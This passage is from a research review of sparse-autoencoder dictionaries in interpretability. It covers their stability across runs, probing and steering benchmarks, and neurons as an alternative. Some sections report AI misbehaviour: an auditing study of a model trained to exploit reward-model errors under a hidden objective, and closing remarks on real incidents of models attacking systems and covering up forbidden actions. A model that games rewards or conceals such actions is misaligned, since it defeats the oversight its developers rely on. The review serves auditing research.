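*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known attempt at a remedy, developed for image networks. An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere, but an archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. To keep this practical, the method first clusters the data and takes these averages over the cluster centers. A relaxed version lets each direction move slightly away from such an average.

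On the image network DINOv2, the average similarity between matched directions from different runs was 0.54 for the TopK SAE and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. Both explained about 89 percent of the variance. In collages of known objects, archetypal SAEs detected individual objects with about 95 percent accuracy, compared with 81 to 83 percent for TopK SAEs.

Brzozowski and Chung found a simpler explanation for the stability. All the archetypal runs began with the same cluster centers as their directions, so their dictionaries were identical before training. The ordinary SAEs began at different random points. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start as the archetypal runs and measured the distance between two finished dictionaries, where 0 means identical.

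| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAE was the most stable once it had the shared start. In a separate test on Pythia, ordinary and archetypal SAEs both started from random points. After 50 million tokens, the distance between runs had fallen to 0.17 for ordinary SAEs but only to 0.35 for archetypal ones. The archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence.

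These experiments cover only one class of images and one layer of a small language model, and did not include a search for the best settings, so the constraint may help elsewhere. They also don't overturn the result on collages. But they show that agreement between runs doesn't imply that the data determine the dictionary. Readers can make the same mistaken inference about published dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned that DeepMind had used one seed for its whole Gemma Scope collection, which may explain why another study could match features so well across layers.

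Gerasimov and colleagues avoided a shared starting point by pooling the features of many independent runs. They kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires training several SAEs and discards any real feature that only a few runs find.

### What a second dictionary can refute

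If two equally good dictionaries differ, neither has been shown to be the one complete list of a network's features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing its size to suit the task. Under both conclusions, individual features can still be accurate, just as "blue" plus "square" and "blue square" both correctly describe the same picture.

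Instability is a bigger problem for claims that depend on the whole list of features. It gives auditors another reason not to conclude that a model lacks a concept when the dictionary has no feature for it, since a different seed might have found one. An explanation of how a model reaches an answer is also doubtful if its steps are features that appear in only one run, unless interventions confirm those steps.

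It is not yet known whether a unique list of features exists. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features, and they concluded that SAEs diverge with scale. The number of shared features can still grow, since their 42 percent of 32,768 features is about 13,800 and their 30 percent of 131,072 is about 39,300, although the two figures come from different models. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts a growing core of common features surrounded by rarer ones that have not yet settled. Gerasimov and colleagues' data fit this, since stable features were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. Paulo and Belrose saw a similar tendency, but they also found many unshared features that were active more often than the shared ones, which the theory does not readily explain.

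## Do dictionary features help with tasks that require understanding the model?

Two dictionaries can disagree about a network's features and still both help people find its faults. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps, without knowing the true features, by building a fault into a network and seeing whether people given the explanation find the fault. Two studies of image classifiers did this before dictionaries became popular.

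### Would you sell this dog classifier?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw dog photographs with the network's predictions and saliency maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some networks were sound. Others relied on the background, had trained on wrong labels, had lost the trained weights of their top layer, or had to classify breeds they had never seen. The table gives the median ratings for three of these cases.

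| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, overwhelmingly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. They rejected the networks with a random top layer or unfamiliar breeds for the same reason. The maps would have been little help in detecting wrong labels. In a separate classifier for birds and dogs, the map for a mislabeled training image looked much like the map from a network that had learned the correct label.

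A network that relies on the background is harder to spot from its predictions, because they can still be correct. When the researchers placed every bird in front of the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, the saliency maps correctly gave the background a lot of weight. Most participants in the user study noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the network. Accurate maps therefore did not reliably lead participants to the right decision. Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants could judge the predictions because they knew what dogs look like, and might rely more on maps in an unfamiliar field.

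### A cue nobody has mentioned

In the second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations reveal a fault that the user does not already suspect. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on this cue if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the cue's class more than 85 percent of the time. In a normal network, this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

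The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible misleading cues but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of the most influential training images, or predictions alone. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect that a network relied on a misleading cue. Among warned participants, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues.

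This is to be expected, because a saliency map can highlight a hospital tag only if the photograph contains one, and TCAV tests only the concepts the user thinks of. The maps also raised false alarms by seeming to show reliance on a cue that the network ignored. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It looks for differences between the explanations of networks with and without the fault. But someone inspecting a single network has no copy without the fault to compare it with, and may not notice a difference that a measurement can detect.

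Dictionaries could fill this gap because they list concepts without the user having to name them first. Someone browsing the features that affect a diagnosis might come across "hospital tag" without looking for it. But in most tests of dictionaries, the researcher chooses the concept beforehand.

### SAEs on 113 classification problems

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no problems, such as whether a newspaper put a headline on its front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each problem, they trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of a text. The SAE method was sparse probing with more than one feature, usually a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They compared it with five methods that used the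 activations directly, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network.

The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new data. They compared the practitioner's results with and without SAEs among the options. Choosing on validation data prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data. They scored methods by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 problems, and the average score was slightly lower than without SAEs.

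Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts is less likely to learn chance patterns in the sample. But SAEs did not improve performance on average with as few as 2 training examples, with one class making up only 5 percent of the data, or with up to half of the labels flipped. They also often did worse than logistic regression when the new texts differed from the training texts. One feature recognized the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did work in several languages, so users have to check whether each feature works across languages.

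An earlier test by Anthropic researchers had slightly favored SAEs. It combined each feature's activations across all tokens of a text instead of using only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their problems, the share on which SAEs won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The share fell to 8.7 percent when they gave the competing methods a good way to use all the tokens too. In their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that they were "initially tricked by promising results" several times, and that the improvements disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

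These results are stronger evidence against using SAEs as classifiers than against the accuracy of their features. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples can find the relevant direction by itself, so the researchers acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary might offer only a small advantage.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to practical safety work: detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear classifiers, which needed little compute. The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority because of this result and parallel work.

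### Steering with the right features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for steering as well as detection, using Gemma 2 models. It tests how well each method can detect a given concept in text, and how well it can make the model bring up the concept while still following the user's instructions. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Simple methods such as the difference of averages were best at detection. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning the model came second.

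The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage in one respect. The competing methods learned from labeled examples of each concept, whereas the SAE feature was usually chosen because its automatic label named the concept. Such a label may describe the inputs that activate the feature but not the effect of steering with it.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an input score, for how well it captures a pattern in the text, and an output score, for how clearly it affects what the model writes. Few features scored high on both. Discarding the features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, which brought SAEs close to methods that use labeled examples. The poor results of earlier SAE steering were therefore partly due to the choice of features. *Steering LLMs?*, the 2026 reply to *AxBench*,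 argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

If a dictionary and a simpler method steer equally well, the dictionary's advantage is that it needs no labeled examples for each new concept. That advantage matters less when a prompt works. Good steering also does not show that individual features are accurate, because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries did as well as trained ones at editing facts in the RAVEL test.

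### The right direction but no activation

A small experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows how a feature can be useful for steering but useless for detection. Bal trained TopK SAEs on a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 of them and dropping the other 10. For each of the 22, Bal found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity and counted a cosine of at least 0.9 as a recovery. Bal then checked whether the matched dictionary feature was active when the true feature was present, and how removing or adding the dictionary feature changed the output.

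The better SAE recovered all 22 features by this standard. But two of the matched dictionary features were not active on any of 500 inputs that contained the true feature, although their cosines were above 0.999. This happened because the network had stored some features as pairs pointing in opposite directions. If one feature is +1 on an axis and the other is −1, a dictionary feature that computes ReLU(x) has an activation of 2 when x is 2 but 0 when x is −2, so it can't detect the second feature. A researcher can still steer with it by subtracting its direction instead of adding it. In the experiment, this moved the two undetected features 203 and 310 times as much as it moved the others on average.

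This result is partly due to how Bal matches features. Bal ignores the sign of the cosine, but an SAE's activations are never negative, so it can only add a direction. A rule that required a positive cosine would not have counted these two matches as recoveries.

The paper's abstract incorrectly states that up to 77 percent of the features that pass the 0.9 threshold are "causally inert" in a deliberately worse SAE. The 77 percent is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, and only one of those 17 passed the threshold. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 18 features passed, and 3 of them were never active. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2. Only 7 passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those was never active on its concept. These samples are too small to estimate how common the problem is, but they support running the encoder on examples of the concept before using a feature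 found by its direction as a detector, a check that takes little compute.

### Searching without a named concept

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) see a pattern in this mixed record and summarize it in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Someone who can name a concept can usually use simpler methods, such as writing a prompt for it or collecting labeled examples, but these aren't available to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

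Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known example of such a search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and they make mistakes that a language model can exploit. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even if users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three discovered it, using techniques that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behavior and analysis of the training data. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

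This is good evidence that a dictionary can help people find something they had no prior reason to suspect, which the vision explanations failed to do in the 2022 study. It doesn't show that the dictionary was necessary, because the successful teams also had the training data, and techniques without a dictionary contributed to their success. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test more than one model and randomly assign auditors to work with or without a dictionary, much as Adebayo and colleagues assigned people to conditions.

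Dictionaries have a clearer advantage in generating hypotheses about data. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on vectors that summarize whole texts. They selected the features that best predicted an outcome, such as how many clicks a headline received, and had a language model describe each one. A typical description, "mentions being surprised or shocked", becomes a hypothesis about what attracts clicks. On real data, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods. It also used a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power of recent methods that rely on language models throughout.

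Here, though, researchers use the SAE to understand the headlines, not the network. A feature that misdescribes the network's computation can still suggest a good hypothesis, which the researcher can test against the click data.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find flaws in datasets, and checked whether they needed the SAE to do it. In a collection of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, one feature separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on punctuation. This led the researchers to discover that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. When they ran the ordinary logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have led them to the same flaw.

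The other dataset contained sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature was active on ungrammatical text, including many sentences mislabeled as grammatical. A vote among three language models differed from the labels on 25 percent of a sample of 1,000 sentences. On the mislabeled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The two were about equally accurate across all sentences, so the feature must have done somewhat worse on the correctly labeled ones. The researchers also found many of the mislabeled sentences using logistic regression.

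The SAE still had practical advantages. Neuronpedia already has examples and labels for the SAE's features, whereas a researcher has to collect examples to interpret a new classifier. A classifier also gives only one direction for each problem, while a dictionary can separate several concepts that contribute to the answer.

### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

An auditor can also browse a list of the network's own neurons, which requires no extra training. If neurons work as well, the SAE is unnecessary. Researchers rarely considered neurons a serious alternative until 2026, because most seemed impossible to interpret. In OpenAI's 2023 project on labeling neurons, only about 1.7 percent were interpretable even by the most lenient measure.

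Cammarata, who started that project, now estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent are still not understood. Many neurons that seem to mix jobs have an understandable history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If most neurons are like this, researchers can study the network directly instead of training an SAE to approximate it. But the estimate is preliminary, and it measures how well people can make sense of neurons, not how much neurons help with a task.

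Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons predict their activity. A language model that had read a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. A description that is much too broad could pass this test, as with dictionary features. In a stricter test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that a replacement could repair. They also used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Like images optimized to activate a unit, such texts reveal little about the neuron's moderate activations.

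Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output, which can change which neurons seem polysemantic. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to see such effects. It builds on work in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) on finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

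They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These results weaken the argument that researchers need dictionaries because individual neurons mix too many concepts to interpret, but they do not show that neurons give a more complete list of concepts than an SAE does.

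In the companion piece *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them by what activates them and by what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. SAEs have much the same strengths and weaknesses, so a successful audit with a dictionary is weak evidence for dictionaries unless an audit with neurons does worse.

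Arora and colleagues found neurons as sparse as SAE features and built a method that traces circuits through neurons directly. The main evidence for using SAE features instead is that a model may need far more neurons than features. For each token, inneratom-ai counted the neurons that a model needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000, or thousands per layer, whereas an SAE often has around a hundred active features. The comparison is not exact, because an SAE does not have to preserve the predictions equally well.

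inneratom-ai also examined models that send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, as the one that Tigges and colleagues studied does. In two such models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from this sorting of tokens. Whether that also holds for the model in the Goodfire study is unknown. An auditor who reads only the few neurons most relevant to one behavior may not care about the total, but anyone who wants a short description of everything a layer does will.

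### How laboratories use dictionaries in late 2026

Dictionaries are still among the standard tools. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap wrote that most interpretability tools rely on learned features (such as those of SAEs), other directions in activation space, or separate models that describe activations in words, and that few rely on neurons.

Two interpretability teams have changed their purpose. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means trying to solve safety problems directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim used to be understanding networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components.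 It now favors work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that the team increasingly investigates real incidents, in which models attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A dictionary is most likely to be worth building for these cases, because investigators usually can't name the relevant concept in advance or collect labeled examples of it.
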